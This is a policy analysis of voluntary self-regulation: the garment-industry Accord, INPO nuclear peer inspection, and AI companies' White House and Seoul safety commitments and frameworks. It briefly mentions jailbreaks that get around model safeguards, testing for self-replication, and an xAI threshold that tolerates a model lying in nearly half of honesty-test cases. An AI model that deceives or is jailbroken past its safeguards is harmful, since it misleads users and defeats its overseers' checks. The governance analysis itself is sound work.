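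The Bangladesh Accord became the International Accord in 2021, which allowed for programmes in other countries. In 2023 the parties renewed it for three years, with an automatic extension of three more. By September 2026 it had 300 signatories, the most of any version, and their suppliers in Bangladesh and Pakistan employed more than 3.4 million people (International Accord, 2026). Many of these brands joined long after the publicity about Rana Plaza had faded. Joining may have become easier to justify because the inspection system already exists and new supply-chain laws give brands another reason to sign.

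IndustriALL expects renegotiation at the end of 2026 despite the automatic renewal, and fears that brands will try to weaken the terms. When the agreement in Pakistan came up for renewal in January 2026, more than 100 brands signed again, but four, including Hugo Boss and the Polish company LPP, indicated that they would not, according to IndustriALL's *Brands and trade unions renew Pakistan Accord* (2026). The unions called this unacceptable but had no power to stop it, because a binding agreement holds a brand only until its term ends.

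## Peer inspection among US nuclear operators

US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. They have let it inspect them for more than 45 years, although no law requires it. INPO is the most often cited example of self-regulation that worked. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes the chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses the plants, as calling INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

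The Three Mile Island accident killed nobody, but the backlash from the public and regulators hurt every company with a reactor. The companies learned that an accident at one plant could harm them all, which is the source of the title of Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Chemical companies learned much the same lesson from Bhopal, but they asked members of Responsible Care to assess themselves, while the nuclear companies sent inspectors to each other's plants.

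### How INPO works

INPO has 300 staff and about 60 people on loan from the industry (Gallier 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*). Its inspection teams include people who run similar plants elsewhere. These inspectors should be harder to fool than the social auditors who visit clothing factories, because they know what a badly run control room looks like. INPO grades each plant from 1 (best) to 4 and monitors its operating data between visits.

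The reports are confidential. This makes it easier for staff to admit mistakes, but people who live near a plant can't find out its grade, although other chief executives can. Reliabilityweb, a trade publication, describes a closed session at INPO's annual conference where the executives see the plants ranked from best to worst. Chemical executives had only their self-assessments to compare.

A poor grade also costs money. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, explains that the industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, uses INPO's inspections when it sets premiums and covers only INPO members. A company that left INPO would therefore have to find another insurer, which makes membership less voluntary than it looks.

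If a plant doesn't improve, INPO can take the matter to the company's board. According to a presentation published by the think tank CSIS, this pressure can lead to new executives or even a shutdown. INPO had less influence at first. Some members challenged it during its first five years, and after a review by senior executives the industry gave it more authority.

### Peach Bottom

INPO's best-known intervention was at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by Philadelphia Electric. In December 1984 an INPO evaluation found "clear evidence of declining performance" and described the problems as longstanding, according to a chronology by TMIA, a local campaign group. The next year an NRC inspector saw an operator dozing at the controls. The problems continued until March 1987, when the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty.

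Philadelphia Electric then had to convince the NRC that it could run the plant safely. In early 1988 INPO's president wrote to the company's directors. He blamed senior management and doubted it would change. Within a few months the company's president and its chief executive had both left. The plant restarted in 1989 under new leadership.

Trout, citing Rees, says INPO "orchestrated" the removal of two top executives at a plant owner by leaking damning information to the NRC. He doesn't name the company, but the description fits Philadelphia Electric. If so, INPO's influence over the board depended partly on the regulator, because the directors needed the NRC's permission to restart a plant that was losing money every day.

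INPO had identified the decline more than two years before the shutdown, but its private warnings did not fix it. The NRC had also seen warning signs and let the plant keep running. INPO probably contributed most by making the directors replace the people responsible. Otherwise, the company might have avoided replacing them by promising better training and discipline.

### The safety record

In the early 1980s a typical US reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year. By the 2000s the average was below one. These shutdowns, known as scrams, are a useful measure because each one means something went wrong, even if the safety systems worked. The reactors also became more reliable, producing 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and 88% in 2000.

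Rees gives INPO much of the credit for the industry's transformation. His book is the most detailed account of how peer pressure worked inside the industry, but it cannot show how much plants would have improved without INPO. According to INPO, every company licensed to run a US commercial reactor has belonged continuously, so there are no non-members for comparison.

Regulation and experience could also explain a good deal of the fall in scrams. After Three Mile Island, the NRC demanded better operator training, control rooms and emergency plans. Many reactors were also new in 1980, and their operators were still learning to run them. Changes of ownership can't explain most of the fall, because it came before the late 1990s, when companies that owned several plants began buying reactors from smaller utilities and could share experienced managers between them.

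Operators also had a financial reason to improve. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho that recovering from even a simple scram costs about $10 million. Six fewer scrams a year would therefore save a plant $60 million, so some companies would surely have tried to reduce them without INPO. INPO could still have helped by showing them how. Camacho cites a 1998 model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. The model supports INPO's claim to have made a difference, but its estimate depends on what its builders assumed would have happened without INPO.

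The absence of another meltdown since Three Mile Island is weaker evidence for peer inspection than it seems. Roughly a tenth of all US commercial reactor operation took place before that accident. If the risk had stayed constant, a single accident of that scale would have had about a one in ten chance of falling in that period. The companies also founded INPO because of the accident, and any rare disaster is likely to be followed by a long period without another.

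#### Davis-Besse

The industry came close to another serious accident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002 workers there found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick was holding back the high-pressure cooling water. The corrosion had developed over several years, during which INPO and the NRC both inspected the plant. The NRC had wanted the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001, but agreed to let it run until February 2002.

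Davis-Besse is a serious failure for INPO because peer inspectors are meant to find neglected problems. It also suggests a limit to the argument that safety pays for itself. A scram costs a company money immediately, so managers want to prevent the next one. Slow corrosion costs nothing until it causes a leak, and looking for it keeps the plant shut longer. Responsible Care may have done little about pollution for a similar reason.

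Other plants besides Davis-Besse also had poor safety cultures. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017) reviews problems at US plants over two decades and credits the NRC with making many owners fix them. The regulator therefore seems to have remained necessary even after INPO was well established.

### Why it was possible

When INPO began, most of its members were regional monopolies, so they could share safety improvements without losing customers to one another and could usually pass the cost on in electricity prices. They ran similar reactors, and there were few enough of them for their chief executives to meet in one room.

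They also shared the cost of accidents. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, every reactor owner may have to contribute to compensation after a major accident at any US plant. Devanney, a blogger and critic of the NRC, argues that this made the owners one another's insurers. But these shared payments date from 1975, and the companies did not start inspecting one another until after Three Mile Island. The financial link probably mattered less than an accident that had damaged them all.

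The NRC could close any plant, which gave companies a strong reason to listen when INPO warned them. Trout also reports an argument that INPO needs a constant threat of tougher regulation to stay effective. That argument may soon be tested, because the NRC plans to reduce its inspections of power plants. Its chair has justified many of the agency's changes by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. If INPO helped create that culture but depends on the NRC, fewer government inspections could weaken both INPO and the culture.

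New companies are also less willing to join. Camacho found in April 2026 that only one of the nine companies in a government programme for new reactors belonged to INPO's supplier programme. An adviser to one startup, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit. In July TerraPower became the first advanced reactor company to join INPO itself (Nuclear News, *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*, 2026). If others stay out, researchers may finally have non-members to study, but their reactors will differ too much from existing ones for a simple comparison.

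### An INPO for AI

Other industries have considered copying INPO. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a White House commission discussed a similar body for offshore drilling, and the commission's co-chairman said it would supplement strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal (2010).

In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) draw lessons from nuclear power and aviation for groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, the frontier developers' association. Trout would go further and require developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual insurer that they own together. The insurer could set safety standards and check that developers followed them, much as INPO and its insurer do between them. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, but it did not fund his research.

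The heads of the leading AI companies prefer other forms of oversight. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a regulator like the one for US aviation, with the power to block a model's release. Sam Altman of OpenAI favoured an international forum like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted a version of FINRA, the body through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves under government supervision.

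The Frontier Model Forum does much less than INPO. It publishes technical reports, helps members share information and runs groups on subjects such as biological and cyber risks. One group, described in the Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, is developing a shared understanding of how AI could contribute to nuclear threats and how to test for that risk. This work is useful, but the Forum does not send teams to inspect its members or grade them against one another.

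Thomas (2026) says in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that the Forum lacks legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. INPO has never had legal authority or compulsory membership either. The Forum could start inspecting and ranking its members without a new law if the members agreed. Their circumstances differ from those of the nuclear companies in several ways that give them less reason to agree.

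| Condition | US nuclear operators when INPO began | Frontier AI developers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Few companies, all taking part | Yes | Few, but xAI was outside the Forum in April |
| No competition for customers | Mostly | No, they compete intensely |
| One company's accident harms all | Yes, as Three Mile Island had shown | Probably, but no catastrophe has tested it |
| A regulator can stop a company operating | Yes, the NRC licensed every plant | Only in part, with no general US licensing law |
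| Agreed measures of safety | Some, such as scrams | None that cover the most serious risks |

Competition is probably the hardest of these problems to solve. INPO has survived the arrival of competitive electricity markets in many states, but plants all sell the same product, and a visiting engineer is unlikely to learn anything that would cost the host plant customers. An OpenAI engineer inspecting Anthropic might see training methods that would be very valuable to a rival. This makes it hard to copy one of INPO's best features, its use of inspectors who do the same job elsewhere.

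A full-time staff could reduce that problem. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026), Thomas suggests permanent employees carry out the audits, while staff on loan from the companies help write the rules. He also thinks Congress should exempt this cooperation from competition law.

The government's position is less clear. Thomas reports that in 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 model, and that officials put similar pressure on OpenAI. They later lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. So the government can sometimes stop a model, but a developer can't easily predict what would make it do so. INPO, by contrast, knew that the NRC had a legal duty to act on evidence of danger. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills in Congress that would give a new regulator the power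 to block dangerous models.

#### The planned standards authority

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are nevertheless trying to create a stronger industry body. OpenAI confirmed the effort in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies hope to launch the body by early 2027 and may call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), it would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors, but its enforcement powers are undecided.

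The companies based the plan on FINRA but left out government oversight, and no law would require anyone to join. This would make it more like INPO than FINRA, except that the NRC backed INPO. The plan's coverage may also be incomplete. Li Jia (2026), writing for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reports that Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to face its first assessments.

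Outside checks may begin sooner. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The commitment is voluntary and sets no deadline for finishing the audits. INPO's inspectors work for the industry as a whole, but each AI company would hire its own auditor, which creates the same conflict of interest as in clothing audits. The planned standards authority could reduce the conflict by choosing and paying the auditors itself, instead of only certifying them.

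## The 2023 White House AI commitments

In May 2023 President Biden met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. In July those four companies, along with Amazon, Meta and the startup Inflection, agreed to eight voluntary safety commitments at the White House. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

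Officials made clear that they also meant to regulate. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the pledges as "an important bridge to government action" and said the administration was preparing an executive order. The companies said they intended to keep the pledges until regulations covered substantially the same issues. Signing was therefore unlikely to prevent regulation, but it may have given companies some influence over what regulators would later expect.

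### What the companies promised

The full text of the commitments, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), includes some promises that a company could clearly break and others that it could hardly fail to keep. The text refers to red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model do harmful things. It also refers to a model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. A thief who copied them could run the model without the developer's safeguards. Bug bounties, which the text also mentions, are rewards for outsiders who report flaws.

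| Pledge | Specific enough to break | Too vague to break |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-team models | Use independent experts for "all major public releases" | Give "significant attention" to each listed risk |
| 2. Share information on risks | "Establish or join a forum" | "Work toward information sharing" |
| 3. Protect unreleased weights | Limit access to staff who need it, and run a programme to detect insider threats | Keep weights in an "appropriately secure environment" |
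| 4. Reward outsiders who report flaws | Offer bounties or prizes, or add AI to an existing bounty programme | Which flaws the rewards must cover |
| 5. Identify AI-generated audio and images | Build a tool that checks whether the company's system made something | How "robust" a watermark must be |
| 6. Report on models publicly | Publish a report on each significant new model, including safety tests | Leave out what would not be "responsible" to disclose |
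| 7. Research risks to society | Nothing | "Commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams" |
| 8. Use AI on society's greatest challenges | Nothing | "Support research and development" |

None of the eight commitments had a deadline. The only thing companies had to publish about their own conduct was a report on each significant new model, which also had to cover their red-teaming and safety procedures. Fortune (2023) noted that the pledges called for some outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them accountable.

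It was also unclear which models the pledges covered. In the July version, the parts about particular models applied only to those more powerful than "the current industry frontier", which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. If "current" meant July 2023, these parts would soon cover most leading models, but if the frontier moved with the industry, a company that stayed slightly behind its rivals would never have a model in scope. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), applied them to models more powerful than the company's own best, and called for companies to consider the listed risks only "where relevant" to the model.

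A year after the first pledges, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* gave examples of what the vague wording allowed. OpenAI reportedly rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o through in a week, but the pledge set no minimum for testing. Google, Microsoft and Meta technically complied with bug bounties that excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Microsoft and Meta came closer to breaking a promise because they did not appear to test for self-replication, a model's ability to copy itself, which the pledge lists as a risk to test for. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking abilities, which could be a precursor.

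### Scoring the companies

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators and scored all 16 signatories one or zero on each. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator required. Leaks and press reports did not count.

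OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%), Microsoft (73.3%), and Amazon and Meta (66.7% each). Most of the others scored between 37% and 53%. Apple, which had signed less than six months before the cut-off, came last with 13.3%. The average was 53.3% according to the results section and 54% according to the abstract.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights. They averaged 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The results section also gives this average as 22.9%, but that can't be right, because with 11 companies at zero and none above two thirds, the average could not exceed 21%.

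Anthropic's score on model weights shows how companies gained or lost points. Wang and colleagues explain in the longer version of their paper that Anthropic earned the point for detecting insider threats because its safety policy indicated that it had a programme to do so. It missed the point for limiting access to weights because the same policy discussed tools for managing access but did not specifically say that they restricted access to the weights. One more sentence in the policy might have earned the point without any change in the company's practices.

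Some of the scoring rules were stricter than the pledges. Companies had promised to set up bounties or to add AI to an existing bounty programme. Adobe added AI to its existing programme, which fulfils the promise as written, but it got only one of two points because the study scored the two options separately. Eight companies had done at least one of them, so if either had earned full marks, the average for this commitment would have been 50% instead of 34%.

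Other rules were generous. Anthropic automatically received all four points for watermarking because it made no audio or image models. Without those indicators, it would have scored 77%.

Two researchers scored every company independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or 76%. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement. But companies earned about half of all the points, so two people awarding points at random at that rate would have agreed about half the time. Much of the disagreement came from the wording of the pledges, and the researchers settled it by discussion. OpenAI led Anthropic by a single point, so their order means little.

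### Disclosure or conduct?

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company that protected its model weights very well but said nothing about it would score zero. Companies never promised to publish evidence beyond what belonged in their reports on new models, and they may have good reasons to keep their security arrangements secret.

According to the study, companies could usually disclose more without harming themselves. For each of the three indicators on model weights, at least one company had published enough to earn the point, so others could presumably do the same. The companies had made their promises publicly and said they supported transparency. They also controlled their own scores, since the study used only what they chose to publish.

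This is a good argument for more disclosure, but it doesn't show that a company scoring zero has poor security. Some signatories hardly develop models of their own. Meta, which scored zero, releases the weights of its Llama models to the public, so it only had to protect them until release. The 17% average reflects how little outsiders can confirm, and actual protection could be much better.

The objection does not apply to public reporting, because the companies promised to publish those reports. They averaged 64% on that commitment in the longer version of the paper. Amazon, for example, described its red-teaming but not the results, which reports should include under the pledge. If the pledge covered the model, Amazon kept only part of its promise.

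Scoring public statements can also make companies look better than they are. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. OpenAI got full marks for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, but an independent researcher had told the publication Transformer in 2024 that OpenAI's bounty programme excluded problems with the models themselves.

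### The elections accord

The Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, tested a different set of promises by asking companies directly. In February 2024, 20 technology companies promised to take "reasonable precautions" against AI-generated content that deceives voters, according to PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024). The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* explains that the accord covered faked audio, video and images of candidates and election officials, as well as false information about how to vote. The accord eventually had 27 signatories, and its eight commitments included detecting such content, educating the public and being open about company policies.

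Companies had three opportunities to report their progress. According to the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), 85% gave some information to Senator Mark Warner, who wrote to them in May 2024. Fewer than half provided the update that the accord's website invited for September, and only 12 answered the request the Brennan Center sent in December. On average, companies addressed 66.4% of the eight commitments.

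The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) rated each commitment as met, partly met or not met, and accepted companies' statements as true. The ratings depended heavily on how companies wrote their answers. Google's website update mentioned media literacy only in general terms and was rated "partly met" for public education, while its letter to Warner listed specific projects and a €25 million investment and was rated "met". About two thirds of the "not met" ratings were given because a company had submitted no report.

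Silence is harder to excuse here than in the White House study, because companies had promised to be transparent and several people had asked them for information. The Brennan Center also asked about the White House pledges. Schrantz (2025), replying for Amazon, described how the company encrypted customers' data but not how it protected its own model weights. Google answered pledge by pledge and said it kept its models in its own infrastructure, but did not mention who could access the weights or whether it had an insider-threat programme. Both companies may have left out these details for security reasons, but their replies suggest that asking a company is not enough to find out whether it has kept its pledges.

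### What the pledges changed

Neither study can show that the promises changed anything, because both examined only companies that had signed, and only after signing. A better test would also score the same companies before July 2023 and compare them with developers that never signed, such as xAI.

Companies were already doing some of what they promised. Google told the Brennan Center that its commitments built on work it had begun in 2014. The evidence Wang and colleagues list includes a page about Meta's AI education programme from 2022, the year before the commitments. Every signatory earned the point for describing what its models could do, which companies have a commercial reason to do anyway. The elections accord also overlapped with existing policies. Meta, TikTok and Google already required users to disclose realistic AI-generated content, according to Michigan Public's *Tech giants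 pledge action against deceptive AI in elections* (2024).

Other things did change after the White House pledges. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in the same month that they promised to establish or join such a body. OpenAI and Anthropic later agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to their models for testing. Adobe extended its bug bounty to its image generator. The Forum may be the clearest effect of the pledges, since rivals don't often cooperate without a reason. But the companies could have planned the Forum and the pledges together, and the testing agreements also depended on the government creating the institute.

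The differences between signatories reflect the kinds of companies they were more than the effect of the pledges. Members of the Forum averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other companies. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signatories' business practices already fitted the pledges better, which would be a selection effect.

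Companies therefore probably used the pledges to coordinate and publicise work they were mostly doing or planning already. There is little evidence that the pledges led any company to do anything expensive. Members of the UN Global Compact similarly adopted inexpensive measures without making expensive improvements.

### The pledges under the next administration

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025 but did not undo the pledges. They should still apply by their own terms, because the federal regulation meant to replace them never came. The companies made further pledges in Seoul in 2024, and in September 2026 Trump obtained a new set at the White House.

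Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" after a series of AI security incidents. Each promised internal controls on its models, an external auditor to check them, and a board committee to review the results. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had previously promised them. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it.

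In December the companies and the government's AI task force set deadlines for the accord's four goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Stan reports that the deadline for hiring auditors is 31 December, and that those for control standards and board reviews are in January. These promises are easier to check than most of the 2023 ones, because a company either will or won't have hired an auditor by the deadline. But the accord describes the audits only in broad terms, and the auditors report their findings to a committee of the company's own board.

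The threat of regulation is also weaker now. Biden's officials presented the 2023 pledges as a step towards regulation. The new accord leaves open the possibility that its steps will one day become law, but on the day the companies signed it, Trump promised never to "stifle" the technology.

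## The 2024 Seoul commitments and company safety frameworks

Companies that signed the White House pledges promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, but most had not said what they would do if they found any. In May 2024, at an AI summit held by the British and South Korean governments in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish plans for that situation. They included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, as well as Mistral in France, Samsung and Naver in South Korea, and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) in China.

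Each company agreed to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. A company had to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, explain how it would keep its models below them, and describe what it would do if a model reached one. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text.

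The Seoul commitments improved on the White House pledges, which had no deadlines, because anyone could check in February 2025 whether a company had published a framework. But each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them. Companies could also change their approach as the science developed, provided they publicly explained why.

Companies already had a mixed record on such promises. Four developers had agreed at the previous summit, in Britain, to let outsiders test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute the promised access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

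### Which companies published

Three of the 16 companies had detailed frameworks before they signed, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Four more companies later joined the pledge, bringing the total to 20. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what each company had published as of December 2025.

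| | Original 16 signatories | Joined later |
|---|---|---|
| Had a framework before Seoul | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | None |
| Published a first framework later | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published something else | IBM (a summary of existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI on devices) | None |
| Published no framework | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

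Several companies, including Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, published their safety frameworks in the last days before the deadline. xAI released only a draft and promised a final version within three months, but took six months to publish it.

The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, graded the original signatories just after the deadline. It found that ten of the 16 had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. Meta and xAI were among the ten even though both had published something. Six companies got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-.

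Inflection has a better excuse for not publishing a framework than Mistral and Z.ai do. The pledge covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and Inflection had largely stopped competing to build such models before it signed. Mistral and Z.ai are still building and releasing large general-purpose models, but neither had published a framework by June 2026, 16 months after the deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

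Companies that did publish frameworks have kept revising them. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, five of them since February 2026. But OpenAI's framework did not change between April 2025 and June 2026.

### What a framework contains

Most frameworks consist of promises that the company will add certain safeguards or hold a model back if the model can do a certain dangerous thing. OpenAI's rules on biological and chemical weapons are an example.

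OpenAI has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it gives someone with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole process for certain threats without human help once connected to the right equipment. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases a model that reaches High, and during development for a model that reaches Critical.

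A company can test whether a model has reached a threshold by having biologists write difficult questions and comparing the model's answers with those of experts. A more realistic test is an uplift trial, in which some people attempt a task with the model's help and others attempt it without. These trials are slow and expensive. The Future of Life Institute found that no company had run one on the flagship models the institute assessed in 2026.

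A committee of OpenAI staff called the Safety Advisory Group then reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. The procedure is clear, but an outsider would struggle to prove that OpenAI had broken it, because OpenAI itself decides whether help was "meaningful" and whether its safeguards were sufficient.

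Other companies leave just as much to their own judgement, as both the Future of Life Institute and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) show.

| Company | Harm it aims to prevent | How it defines its thresholds | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Includes more than 50 deaths in one incident, or $1 billion in damage | Mostly in words | Has a Responsible Scaling Officer who shares some decisions with the chief executive |
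| OpenAI | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Mostly in words | Chief executive or a delegate |
| Google DeepMind | "Severe" harm, with no figure | In words | An "appropriate governance function" |
| Meta | Catastrophic outcomes, with no general figure | Test scores for some cyber risks, but none disclosed for chemical and biological risks | The board has no stated power over releases |
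| xAI | More than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage | Test scores for some risks | Not defined |

Anthropic's figures come from a separate document that it wrote to comply with new laws. The company's older policy uses "catastrophic" for much worse events, such as threats to human survival.

A numerical threshold is easier to check, but it isn't necessarily strict. One of xAI's limits allows it to release a model that lies in just under half the cases in an honesty test. A company could easily meet that limit without making anyone much safer.

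METR also found that nine of the 12 published frameworks had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting a release, and eight had conditions for halting development. On a strict reading, the Seoul pledge calls for all three, and only six companies had all three: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Ten of the original 16 signatories therefore still lacked a framework or at least one of these elements ten months after the deadline.

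Even that count is generous, because METR recorded whether an element was present and did not grade its strength. For example, METR credited Naver with a condition for halting releases, although Naver's framework says only that "in theory, there may be cases" in which it should not deploy a system. Several leading companies have since weakened their promises to stop.

### How outsiders score the companies

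In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the same 12 frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from practices in nuclear power, aviation and finance. Most of them work at SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

These scores are alarming partly because companies could do better with existing practices, even though AI risk management is new. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company adopting the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest for governance, which covers things like audits and who is responsible for risk. There the best practices added up to 75%, and the median was 20%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audit, which is common in other industries and needs no new science.

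Like the White House scores, the study's scores reflect only what companies wrote down. But in Seoul the companies promised to put these things in writing, so low scores matter here even if actual practice is better.

The Future of Life Institute's index covers much more than frameworks. Its July 2026 edition assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including testing, whistleblowing and harms their products had caused. Staff collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew about. The institute averaged their grades, first within each area and then across the six.

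| Company | Overall grade, July 2026 | Change since December 2025 | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | None | B- |
| OpenAI | C | Down from C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | None | C |
| Meta | D+ | Up from D | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | Down from D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | None | D- |
| xAI | F | Down from D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | Down from D | F |
| Mistral | F | New to the index | F |

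The companies' ranking is probably more reliable than the small changes between editions. OpenAI fell to a C with a score of 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, and the institute had also added two indicators about real-world harm and changed the panel slightly. Having a poor framework raised a company's framework grade only slightly. xAI's earned a third of a grade more than Z.ai and Alibaba got without one.

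The institute also campaigns for regulation, so low grades help its case. When the previous edition came out, its president, Max Tegmark, complained that American AI companies were "less regulated than restaurants" and that they lobbied against binding standards, The American Bazaar reported. Of the ten indicators for information sharing, one is whether a company answered the institute's survey, and another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. A company could reject the ban and still be open about its safety work.

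This probably didn't distort the grades much. Z.ai's chief executive signed the statement and the company answered the survey, but it still got a D for information sharing. The reviewers work outside the institute, although at least one also leads a group that campaigns for AI regulation. The institute publishes its evidence, so readers can check the grades against it.

The Midas Project isn't neutral either. It says governments have a "critical role" in making sure companies don't profit from promises they fail to keep. SaferAI's study reached similar conclusions about frameworks, but this is only partial confirmation because the Future of Life Institute based its framework indicators on SaferAI's.

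### Late and missing reports

A framework describes what a company intends to do. Outsiders depend on the system card, a report on a particular model's abilities, tests and safeguards, to learn what the company did with that model. Shorter versions are often called model cards. The most prominent disputes since Seoul have concerned companies that released a model before publishing its report, or that never published one.

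Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, and within days anyone could use it free in the Gemini app. Google said that the release was "experimental", that it had tested the model for safety, and that a card would follow. In mid-April it published a six-page card that did not mention its safety framework, and it added more detail at the end of the month. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise. Google replied that it was keeping the promise and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

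Google's position was defensible on the wording, because the Seoul text commits companies to report publicly on what their models can do but sets no deadline. The parliamentarians had the better argument about the text's purpose. People who want to know whether a model is safe need the report before millions of others start using it, even if the company calls the release experimental, because that label doesn't prevent misuse.

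OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, known as a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. A month later it opened a web page with safety test results for its models, including GPT-4.1. The page was a sensible response to criticism, but it did not settle who should decide which models need a full report.

xAI gave less of an explanation. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 and called it the most intelligent model in the world, so it could hardly claim that the model was not at the frontier. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the lack of a system card. xAI published a model card on 20 August, six weeks after the release and on the same day as its final safety framework.

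Companies improved in some ways after these disputes. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it published a separate report on the tests required by its safety framework. Public criticism may have contributed, but European rules for general-purpose models had also taken effect in August.

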